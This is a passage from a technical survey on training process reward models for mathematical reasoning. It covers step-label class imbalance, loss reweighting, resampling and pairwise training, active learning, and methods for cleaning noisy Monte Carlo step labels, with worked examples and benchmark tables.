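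A version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench. Implicit PRM, an earlier method that also derives step scores from outcome labels, averaged 43.2 with the same backbone and dataset. Both scores are far below the 73.5 of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier, which was trained on step labels. Nikulkov didn't add the consistency losses to a classifier trained on step labels, so these results don't show whether the losses would improve one.

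*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines step labels with outcome labels. Its model carries a state from one step to the next. The outcome label trains only the final state, while step labels and the propagation determine the earlier states. This avoids treating every step as correct just because the final answer is right.

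## Uneven classes: correct steps outnumber wrong ones

A step classifier learns mostly from correct steps, whatever the loss, because there are more of them. This can happen even when half of the solutions are flawed. For example, a dataset might contain two eight-step solutions, one correct and one with its first error at step 4. If labeling stops at the first error, the correct solution has eight positive labels and the flawed one has three positives and one negative, so 1 label in 12 (8%) is negative. If every step after the error also counts as wrong, 5 labels in 16 (31%) are negative.

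When labeling stops at the first error, the share of negative labels is the average chance that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. If a policy has a 5% chance of error at each step, about 5% of the labels are negative, even though 34% of its eight-step solutions contain an error. Better policies produce more skewed data, and sampling more solutions from the same policy doesn't reduce the skew.

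Lightman and colleagues count 73.1% of steps in PRM800K as correct, but only 14.2% of solutions end correctly. In the first phase of labelling, when people rated several candidates for each step, 58.6% of steps were correct and 85.1% of solutions ended correctly. In the second phase, the share of correct steps rose to 74.1%, while the share of solutions ending correctly fell to 13.2%. The remaining 26.9% of steps in the full dataset probably includes neutral ones, since Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, count 76% of PRM800K's labels as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad.

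### What the skew does to a classifier

Under cross-entropy, the ideal score for a step is the share of correct steps among those that look the same to the model, even when the classes are uneven. But having more correct steps than wrong ones raises the amount of evidence needed to flag a step as wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a step is correct are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely its text is for a correct step than for a wrong one. With 11 correct steps for each wrong one, a step scores below 0.5 only if its text is more than 11 times as likely for a wrong step as for a correct one, while with 11 correct steps for every 5 wrong ones, the text only has to be more than 2.2 times as likely. At the 11-to-1 ratio, a classifier that ignored the text and gave every step 0.92 would agree with 92% of the labels but find no errors.

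The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd comes close to this on hard problems. Here are its results on all four parts of ProcessBench, next to those of their classifier trained on PRM800K:

| Subset | Math-Shepherd: errors found | Math-Shepherd: sound solutions passed | PRM800K: errors found | PRM800K: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.4% | 95.9% | 53.1% | 95.3% |
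| MATH | 18.9% | 96.6% | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4% | 93.8% | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0% | 95.0% | 29.8% | 86.1% |

Imbalance and label error are both possible causes of the gap between the two classifiers. Rollouts sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, and that step is then labelled correct. This trains the classifier to accept errors and leaves fewer steps labelled wrong. Imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because rollout labels aren't clearly more skewed than human ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues used rollouts to label the steps in about 300,000 solutions, and 81% of the steps were labelled correct.

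Classifiers trained on cleaner labels can also accept too many wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter classifier on PRMBench, a benchmark whose errors were made by altering correct steps. The classifier accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of the wrong ones. The paper describes this bias as common to step classifiers and to PRMs that write a critique first, but GenPRM-7B, which writes critiques, is an exception in its results. It accepted only 52.3% of correct steps and rejected 73.9% of wrong ones.

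### What a missed error costs

Agrawal and colleagues also calculate the effect of such mistakes on Best-of-N. Suppose a classifier gives each solution a yes or a no, and the test picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the classifier accepts, and $\beta$ the share of correct solutions that it rejects. As N grows, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

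$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0$, the limit is 0.69, no matter how many solutions the policy generates. With $\alpha = 0$, the limit is 1 for any $\beta$ below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong solutions caps accuracy, while rejecting correct ones only slows the search.

The second half of that conclusion holds only for a classifier that never accepts a wrong solution. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.3 and the classifier starts rejecting half of the correct solutions, the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.53. For a given policy, the limit depends on the ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, so a remedy that catches more errors by rejecting more solutions of both kinds, correct and wrong, may not raise it.

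### Class weights

The most direct remedy is to multiply the loss on wrong steps by a weight $w$:

$$L = -c\log s - w(1-c)\log(1-s)$$

If a share $p$ of similar steps is correct, the average loss is $-p\log s - w(1-p)\log(1-s)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the new ideal score:

$$s = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}$$

Weighting negatives threefold turns a true 0.90 into 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30), or 0.75. In terms of odds, the weight divides 9 to 1 by three, giving 3 to 1. A weight of 11 would even out the classes in the two-solution example when labels stop at the first error:

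| True share correct | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 3 | Score, weight 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.04 |

With full balancing, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects a step that has a 90% chance of being right.

Weighting also changes any product of scores. With a weight of 3, the flawed solution in the running example falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the correct one from 0.69 to 0.35. Their order stays the same, but other pairs can swap places. For example, a solution with ten steps at 0.97 has a product of 0.74, so it ranks above a solution with one step at 0.70 and the rest at 1. After weighting, the products are 0.41 and 0.44, so the second solution ranks higher. The weight roughly triples the penalty on a score near 1 but less than triples it on a lower score, so long solutions lose the most.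 Ranking by the minimum score does not change, because the weight never changes the order of two individual scores.

A developer who knows the weight can undo the shift by multiplying the odds by $w$ again:

$$p = \frac{ws}{ws + 1 - s}$$

This correction turns 0.75 back into 0.90. It is exact only if the classifier reaches its ideal scores, but it is sensible to apply before multiplying.

Some weighting schemes are gentler than weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes class-balanced weights, which use an "effective number" of examples. A class with $n$ examples gets a weight of $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^n)$, where $\beta$ here is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0$ all classes weigh the same, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach $1/n$. The choice of $\beta$ matters for step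 datasets because they are so large. With 50,000 negatives, 550,000 positives and $\beta = 0.9999$, the two weights differ by less than 1%, so the scheme barely corrects the imbalance.

### Moving the cut-off instead

If the scores are close to ideal, moving the cut-off gives the same verdicts as weighting, without retraining. A weighted score falls below 0.5 exactly when the unweighted one falls below $w/(1+w)$, which is 0.75 for a weight of 3 and 0.92 for a weight of 11. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.75 still picks out step 4, but a cut-off of 0.92 picks out step 3, a correct step that scored 0.90.

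Moving the cut-off doesn't change the scores, so their products still mean the same thing, and developers can choose a different cut-off for each use. But it can't separate a wrong step from a correct one with the same score. Weighting might, by changing which features the backbone learns when wrong steps are scarce, but the algebra above gives no reason to expect this.

### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the weight of steps that the classifier already scores well. If $q$ is the probability it gives to the step's true label, the loss is

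$$L_{focal} = -(1-q)^\gamma \log q$$

In focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, a correct step that scores 0.95 has a weight of 0.0025, while a wrong step with the same score has a weight of 0.90. Most easy steps are correct, so the loss gives errors more relative weight without using class counts. A common variant also adds a class weight.

Without that class weight, focal loss treats the two labels symmetrically. A step with a true share of 0.5 still has an ideal score of 0.5, so an ideal classifier would flag the same steps as before. But the other scores move towards 0.5. With $\gamma = 2$, the ideal score for a true share of 0.90 is about 0.69, and the product of five such scores is 0.16 instead of 0.59.

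Focal loss is riskier when some labels are wrong. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) points out that focal loss emphasises examples with a high loss, while methods for noisy labels usually give them less weight. Focal loss treats a correct step with a negative label like a hard example, so it can emphasise the labelling error.

There seems to be no published ablation of class weights or focal loss on a step classifier, so the case for either rests on the algebra and on results from other classification tasks.

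### Resampling steps or solutions

Developers can also even out the classes by resampling by step, which means masking some of the positive labels while leaving the steps in the text. Keeping a random third of the positive labels has the same effect on the ideal score as tripling the weight on negatives, so the same correction applies.

Resampling by solution is easier but weaker, because each copy of a flawed solution also adds its correct steps. In the two-solution example with labels up to the first error, doubling the flawed solution raises the share of negatives from 8% to 12.5%, and ten copies raise it to 21%. The share always stays below 25%, because the flawed solution has three correct steps and one error.

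Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of resampling on a PRM for problems with images. They repeated the training data that contained wrong steps and had the classifier pick among eight solutions to problems from MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images:

| Copies of data with wrong steps | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling) | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% |
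| 10 | 74.9% |

The largest gain is 0.4 points, or four problems in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Best-of-8 is also a poor test of this remedy because it measures only whether the final answer is correct.

Resampling worked better on a related task. *Arbitrage* (2025) trains a router to decide, at each step, whether to keep a small model's draft or have a larger model rewrite it. Good drafts were about twice as common as the rest. Without resampling, the router was overconfident that drafts were good and rarely called the larger model. Dropping good drafts until the classes were even made its predictions more balanced and more accurate on the rarer class. However, the router predicts which model will do better, not whether a step is correct.

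Another option is to collect more wrong steps. *PSPO* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 wrote mostly correct steps, so it added candidate steps from other models, including the smaller Abel-7B, before people labelled them. This adds new errors instead of repeating old ones. However, if most of the wrong steps come from one model, the classifier may learn to recognise that model's style.

### Pairs and harder negatives

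Training on pairs removes the imbalance, because each pair has one correct and one wrong step. Agrawal and colleagues built about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K, each of two candidate next steps after the same partial solution. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the classifier's outputs for the correct and the wrong step.

They then added harder negatives by treating a later step of the same solution as a wrong next step, reasoning that it comes too early. This raised the number of pairs to about 220,000 without new labelling. Some of these negatives are questionable. In the running example, "x/(3x − 7) = 2/5" would count as wrong immediately after "Call the numerator x", although many people would write that next. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to penalise skipped steps as well as errors.

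The training used a curriculum that moved from easy pairs to hard ones and discarded pairs in which the classifier scored the wrong step higher. All versions started from Qwen's released classifier. These are their results on PRMBench:

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs with added negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% |
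| pairwise loss and curriculum, 132,000 pairs with added negatives | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The cross-entropy run comes closest to testing rebalancing, because its data had as many wrong steps as correct ones. It lowered the share of accepted errors by only 2.3 points, so balancing the classes was not enough, at least for a classifier that had already learned from skewed data. The pairwise loss with the added negatives lowered that share much more. The curriculum probably contributed little, since with 12,000 pairs it changed the result by only about half a point.

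Part of the improvement came at the expense of correct steps, which were rejected three times as often. A stricter cut-off would also reject more wrong steps along with more correct ones, but Agrawal and colleagues compared the classifiers over a range of cut-offs and found that their method balanced the two errors better.

The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. After the third stage of the curriculum, the classifier found more first errors on OlympiadBench (58.5%, up from 54.6%) but passed far fewer error-free solutions (72.6%, down from 85.5%), so its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. On GSM8K, F1 rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.4. The method seems to help most with the artificial errors of PRMBench, and on hard problems the added false alarms lower F1 more than the extra errors found raise it.

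### Choosing which solutions to label

These remedies all use existing labels. When labelling is expensive, developers can instead use active learning, which means choosing solutions to label that are likely to improve the classifier. For PRM800K in 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers convincing wrong-answer solutions, which ended in a wrong answer but got a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. If it had scored steps 4 and 5 of the running example at 0.88 and 0.90, the solution would have been a good candidate, because the product of its step scores would have been 0.63 despite the wrong answer of 7.

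Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to test this choice with human labellers, so they again used the large PRM to supply the labels. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimated that this strategy was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling a random sample, despite the skew it caused in PRM800K.

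With 200 chosen solutions per problem, the classifier performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because selecting a fifth of the pool left too little variety. Retraining the selector on the new labels between rounds didn't produce better classifiers, although it should have helped. The process was unstable for reasons the team couldn't diagnose.

This method needs problems with known answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, instead select solutions by the classifier's uncertainty. They put many classification heads, each with different starting weights, on one backbone. An LLM judge labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' scores average between 0.05 and 0.95 or have a standard deviation above 0.005. The running example would qualify because step 3 has a score of 0.90.

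In a test with 100,000 solutions, this method matched the ProcessBench F1 of training on everything (67.3) with half of the labels, and scored 3.3 points higher than random selection at the same budget. Duan and colleagues then applied it to 1.06 million unlabelled solutions and kept 563,030 for labelling. The classifier trained on them scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's classifier of the same size. To check that the improvement didn't come only from the pool of solutions, they also compared training on 256,000 of the selected solutions with training on 256,000 random ones from the whole pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better results.

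Selecting solutions by uncertainty can miss errors that the model confidently accepts, which are the errors developers want to fix. If every head gives a wrong step 0.99, the solution looks certain and may never reach the judge. Lightman and colleagues' method would catch many of these cases, because the wrong final answer shows that the solution contains an error. The two rules could be combined wherever the correct final answers are known.

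Work from 2026 selects from solutions that already have automatic labels, so it saves training time more than labelling. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that Monte Carlo labels are plentiful but differ greatly in how informative they are, so developers should prioritise whole solutions. *DC-W2S* (2026), on PRMs for biology, sorts steps into four groups by how reliable their labels seem. It then adds solutions one at a time, each time choosing the one richest in the group that is furthest below a quarter of the steps selected so far. This balances the selection by label reliability, but most of the selected steps can still be correct.

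## Wrong labels: where they come from and how to train despite them

Balancing the classes doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and automatic labels often are. Monte Carlo labels record whether rollouts succeed, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step is labeled correct if the policy later fixes the mistake (a false positive), and a correct step is labeled wrong if the policy makes a mistake later (a false negative).

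### The arithmetic of "any of eight"

Suppose a policy continues from step 4 of the running example, "So 5x = 6x − 7". In most rollouts, it gets x = 7 and stops. In a few, it checks 7/14 against 2/5, finds a mismatch, redoes the multiplication and reaches the correct answer, 14. Under the usual hard-label rule, one such rollout out of eight is enough to label step 4 correct. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering, the wrong step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

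If the same policy also succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step in a very hard problem, that step is also labeled "correct" 57% of the time and "wrong" the other 43%. Both steps have the same chance of each label because the rule depends only on the success rate. Drawing more rollouts doesn't fix this. With 16 rollouts, both steps are labeled "correct" 81% of the time, and with 64 they almost always are, so false negatives nearly disappear but false positives become nearly certain.

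Wrong labels also misplace the first error. False positives move it later. Suppose steps 1 to 3 always pass, and a rollout recovers with probability 0.10 from step 4 and 0.05 from step 5. The labels then put the first error at step 4 in 43% of cases, at step 5 in 38%, and nowhere in the remaining 19%. False negatives move it earlier, especially in long solutions. If rollouts succeed 25% of the time after each of ten correct steps, each step passes with probability 0.90, but all ten pass with probability only 0.35.

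### Requiring more successes

An obvious remedy for false positives is to require more than one successful rollout. This table gives the chance that a step is labelled correct:

| Successes needed, out of 8 | Rollouts succeed 10% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.995 |
| 8 | near 0 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

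When the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, requiring three successes out of eight removes nearly all the false positives. But requiring all eight labels as wrong more than half of the correct steps from which the policy succeeds 90% of the time.

In the threshold experiment described under training losses, Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more than one success to label a step correct did not help. ProcessBench F1 was 40.2 whether they required one success or two, then fell steadily to 29.5 as they raised the requirement to all eight. The tie suggests that steps with exactly one success included both correct and wrong steps, so relabelling them all as wrong corrected some labels but introduced new errors.

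*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* repeats the experiment on problems with images, using 16 rollouts per step and two backbones. Requiring one, two and three successes gave F1 scores of 65.1, 64.3 and 63.0 with InternVL2.5-8B, and 65.6, 65.3 and 62.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (This F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1.)

The paper argues that "correct" labels based on very few successes are nevertheless the least reliable ones. Its answer is to leave out solutions with many such labels instead of relabelling them. Each solution gets the score

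$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big) \times R$$

where $p$ is the share of its steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average rollout success rate of those steps. A solution labelled 1, 1, 1, 0 scores 0.21 if $R$ is 0.9, but only 0.04 if $R$ is 0.15. A solution with no wrong step scores at most 0.05.

Training InternVL2.5-8B on the highest-scoring tenth of the solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random tenth. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest-scoring tenth gave 64.6, one point below the full dataset. Reliable labels weren't enough by themselves, since a quarter of the data selected by $R$ alone gave an F1 of 62.8, slightly worse than the 63.4 from a random quarter. Only about 8% of the solutions contained both correct and wrong steps, so a selection that ignores this mix probably gives the model few errors to learn from.

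### How often Monte Carlo labels are wrong

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in January 2026 by Xie, Xu and colleagues, compares Monte Carlo labels with the human labels on a test subset of PRM800K. The rollouts came from seven Qwen2.5 models. With the any-success rule, the Monte Carlo labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps.

The measured accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the steps in the subset are correct. In PRM800K as a whole, labelling every step correct would give an accuracy of about 73%. Mistakes in the human labels also lower the measured accuracy. If people had mislabelled 5% of the steps, even a perfect labeller would match only 95% of the human labels.

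Larger models didn't produce better labels. Rollouts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave 63.1% accuracy, and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model gave 65.5%. This makes sense if a stronger model fails less often after correct steps but recovers more often from wrong ones.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined where each type of error occurs. They ran eight rollouts per step on the solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first step from which every rollout failed with the first error that people had marked. The two positions differed in 51.8% of cases with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This test is stricter than accuracy on single steps because one wrong label can change which step is identified as the first error.

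They then grouped the problems by how often the rollout model could solve them from scratch. Errors flagged too early were concentrated in problems the model rarely solved. With the Qwen model, errors flagged too late occurred mostly in problems it usually solved, but with the Llama model they were spread more evenly. On problems a model solved at least three quarters of the time, the flagged position was usually close to the true one, and large misses were rarer than small ones.

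Wrong reference answers also cause bad labels, because every rollout is then checked against the wrong target. Ding and colleagues found that adding synthetic mathematics problems made their classifier much worse, and suspect many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

### Labels from people and LLM judges

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter backbone on labels from each source:

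| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own solutions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| people, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. Replacing rollout labels with a judge's labels raised F1 by 6.4 points. The human labels did best with less than a third as many solutions, but PRM800K also contains different solutions, many of them chosen because an earlier PRM had wrongly rated them highly. That selection may explain some of its 10-point lead over the judge. Best-of-8 ranks the last three rows in the opposite order, but the margins are small and it only checks final answers.

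PRM800K's quality came partly from discarding labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, they left out the labels collected for quality control and those from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete, which made up about a quarter of the total. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their annotated data. They also had people label each of the 162 solutions in their validation set twice, and settled the disagreements themselves.

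LLM judges have biases of their own. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the table, tends to miss errors. On ProcessBench, it located the first error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, while passing at least 90% of the sound solutions in every subset. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, located 55.7% of the first errors on Omni-MATH but passed only 68.0% of the sound solutions there. A classifier trained on either judge's labels could learn that judge's bias.

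### Keeping solutions on which two sources agree

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so labels they agree on should be more reliable. In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues label every solution with both methods and keep it only if both place the first error at the same step or both find no error.

For example, suppose rollouts give the right error position for 48% of solutions and a judge does for 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right for 29% of solutions and both are wrong for 21%. If the true error is at one step of a five-step solution, the other four steps and "none" are the five possible wrong results. If the two wrong results match in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, that adds 4% of solutions to the 29%. The filter keeps only solutions where the two agree, which is about 33% of them, and 87% of those have the right position.

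Zhang and colleagues' filter kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. The classifier trained on these scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 for one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, the filter saved training time but didn't improve on using the judge's labels alone.

Filtering did much better in the larger experiment described under training losses, where it raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels. Increasing the unfiltered Monte Carlo data from 860,000 to 3 million solutions added only 0.1 points, while increasing the filtered data from roughly 350,000 to 1.5 million added 20. This suggests that wrong labels limit the benefit of more data. But there is no result for a classifier trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million solutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the judge's labels would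 have given without requiring agreement.

Filtering by agreement doesn't remove a wrong label when both sources make the same mistake, and both can miss errors. Judges like Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tend to overlook them, and rollouts can correct them and still reach the right answer. If both happen for the same solution, the filter keeps it with a label of "no error".

A classifier can outperform the judge that helped label its training data. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge. On Omni-MATH, it found 55.2% of first errors, compared with 36.6% for the judge, but it accepted fewer error-free solutions (83.0% against 90.9%).

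Consensus filtering discards a whole solution when the two sources disagree about one position. *DC-W2S*, the biology method from the last section, can instead mask single steps. Its training questions include, for example, whether suppressing one gene in a type of liver cell affects another. An LLM judge labels each step under three prompts, and rollouts provide further labels. The majority label becomes the training label, and the agreement between labellers measures its reliability.

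The agreement score is 1 minus the variance of the labels. With four labellers, it is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.81 for three against one and 0.75 for a tie. The method also averages this score over the 20 most similar steps in the dataset. Steps whose own score and neighbourhood average are both high form the most reliable of its four groups.

However, the neighbourhood score measures only whether labellers agreed on each similar step, not whether similar steps got the same label. If the labellers unanimously call one step wrong and unanimously call 20 nearly identical steps correct, the first step still counts as reliable. Comparing the labels themselves might catch such a case.

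### SCAN: adjusting labels to the rollout model

Ding and colleagues clean Monte Carlo labels without a separate judge. They use the rollout model's success rate on the whole problem, which they call its self-confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each training problem, and the share with the right answer is its self-confidence on that problem.
2. On problems with high self-confidence, solutions with a right answer go straight into the training set with every step labelled correct. This saves computation, since a ten-step solution would otherwise need 80 rollouts.
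3. For solutions with a wrong answer, the model runs eight rollouts from each step in turn, and stops at the first step from which none succeed.
4. That step gets the label 0. The two steps before it get soft labels, and all earlier steps get the label 1.

The soft label is the step's success rate $c_t$ divided by the self-confidence $SC$, with a maximum of 1:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\ 1\right)$$

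Suppose the model solves the fraction problem 80% of the time, and eight rollouts from each of the five steps in the flawed solution give 8, 7, 6, 1 and 0 successes. The any-success rule labels the steps 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which places the error at step 5 instead of step 4. SCAN labels them 1, 1, 0.94, 0.16 and 0. It lowers the label of step 3 only slightly, because that step's success rate of 0.75 is close to the model's usual 0.80, but it lowers the label of step 4 from 1 to 0.16.

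Dividing by the model's self-confidence makes labels from strong and weak models more comparable, but it works only if that self-confidence is reasonably high. If a model solved a problem only 10% of the time, one lucky rollout out of eight would be enough to give a label of 1.

Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench as a stand-in for their unlabelled training data and report that SCAN cut the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of this reduction probably comes from dropping problems that were hard for the model.

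The trained classifiers did well for the size of their datasets. One trained on 101,000 solutions, with labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 for a classifier trained on PRM800K. Adding 97,000 solutions from two other models raised the score to 59.1. The baseline of 19.9 in the paper's abstract is the score of the untrained backbone prompted as a critic, not that of a classifier trained on raw Monte Carlo labels.

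A fairer comparison adds a judge, QwQ-32B, to both sides. With 100,000 solutions each, the classifier scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with SCAN's, so the cleaning raised the score by about 8 points.

On OlympiadBench, the classifier that averaged 59.1 found more first errors than the one trained on PRM800K (44.2% against 35.7%), but it passed only 47.8% of the sound solutions, against 87.3%. SCAN also can't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, because it labels every step of such a solution correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to Monte Carlo estimation in general.

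### Discounting recoveries and replacing disputed labels

Xie and colleagues dealt with false positives when labeling the data and with the remaining errors during training. They began with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, and eight rollouts per step from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

In the labelling stage, an LLM judge reads every rollout that reaches the right answer, along with the problem and the steps before it. If the rollout succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled, it counts as a failure. The any-success rule then applies to the adjusted results. In the running example, suppose two of the eight rollouts from step 4 reach 14, both by redoing the multiplication. Without the judge, step 4 is labelled 1. If the judge catches both corrections, no successes are left and the label becomes 0.

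The judge has to catch every recovery, because a single miss keeps the label at 1. If it catches each one 80% of the time, it catches both of two recoveries with probability 0.64, but all of four with probability only 0.41. A policy good at correcting itself therefore produces labels that are harder to clean. This stage also can't repair false negatives, because it only turns successes into failures.

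The prompt tells the judge to look for corrections and also to decide whether the current step is correct, using the rollout as additional evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary LLM judging rather than from detecting recoveries.

The training stage starts with a classifier trained on these adjusted labels. The classifier then scores all the training steps. Where its score $r_t$ differs from the current label $y_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

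$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta \\ y_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Xie and colleagues train on the revised labels and repeat this twice more, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. Suppose the judge missed a recovery, so step 4 is still labeled 1, but the classifier scores it 0.30. The difference is 0.70, so the new label is 0.30. The first three steps, which score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, keep their labels of 1.

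Under cross-entropy, a label equal to the model's current score produces no gradient. If training continues from the same weights, replacing a label with that score therefore has much the same effect at first as masking it. The new label matters more later, when the score starts to move away from it.

Both stages helped:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
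|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 12.9% | 54.6% | 71.5% |
| recoveries discounted | 44.3 | 20.8% | 55.7% | 74.7% |
| disputed labels also replaced | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% | 75.9% |

F1 rose mainly because the classifier found more errors, and it did not reject sound solutions more often. In the best-of-8 test, with solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the final classifier only matched majority voting, which scored 75.8%. The reported 44.3 is slightly low, since the two accuracies given for each subset imply an average of about 47. The first stage may therefore account for slightly more of the improvement.

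In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The classifier trained on plain labels scored that step 0.89, while the two later versions scored it 0.43 and 0.36. The step is a typical false positive because a rollout could easily recover from the mistake by factoring 481 later.

The paper lists MATH-500, normally a test set, among the sources of its training problems, so its results on MATH need some caution. But F1 also rose by more than 20 points on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so overlap with MATH can't explain the whole improvement.

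### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Replacing labels with the model's own scores can reinforce its errors. Xie and colleagues justify the replacement by saying that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so when a label and a score disagree strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong. But in their own measurements, with the rollout model and judge they used for training, discounting recoveries raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, so nearly a third of the labels still differed.

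Replacing every label that the classifier disagrees with improves the labels only if the classifier is right more often than they are. Suppose the labels are right on 70% of steps and the classifier's predictions on 75%, with both right on 60%. Then only the classifier is right on 15% of steps and only the label on 10%, so replacement fixes 15 labels per hundred and breaks 10. If the method replaces only labels that the classifier strongly disagrees with, the classifier has to be right more often than the labels on those steps.

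A classifier can be more accurate than its training labels if the wrong labels are scattered. If rollouts happen to fail after one correct use of a formula but succeed after 20 similar ones, the classifier learns that such steps are usually correct and classifies the mislabeled step as correct too. *DC-W2S* cites theoretical work with the same condition, that wrong labels should be sparse and surrounded by similar examples with correct labels.

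Systematic mistakes, by contrast, can go uncorrected because the classifier learns them too. In the counting example, the label and the classifier are both wrong on the remaining 15% of steps. Because they agree, those labels stay unchanged. For instance, if the policy nearly always recovers from sign errors, most steps with sign errors are labeled "correct". The classifier learns to accept them, and more rounds of training only make it more confident.

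Replacement can even remove good labels. Suppose a step with a rare type of error is correctly labelled 0, but the classifier was trained on few examples of that error and scores the step 0.90. The rule then replaces the 0 with that score. This is more likely when most training steps are labelled "correct", because uncertain predictions then tend to favour that class.

F1 rose from 44.3 to 57.4 on test labels supplied by people, which is good evidence that replacing labels did more good than harm here. Extra passes over the data are unlikely to explain the rise, because Ding and colleagues found that more than one pass over Monte Carlo labels quickly led to overfitting. But Xie and colleagues compared only the first-stage labels with human ones, not the replacements, so we don't know how many replacements were right or which types of error they removed.

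Developers can check the classifier's label changes by having people label a few hundred of the steps where it disagrees with the original label, counting changes from 0 and from 1 separately. They can also split the data in half and use a classifier trained on one half to check the labels in the other, so that it can't have memorised the labels it is checking.

### Labels checked by formal tools

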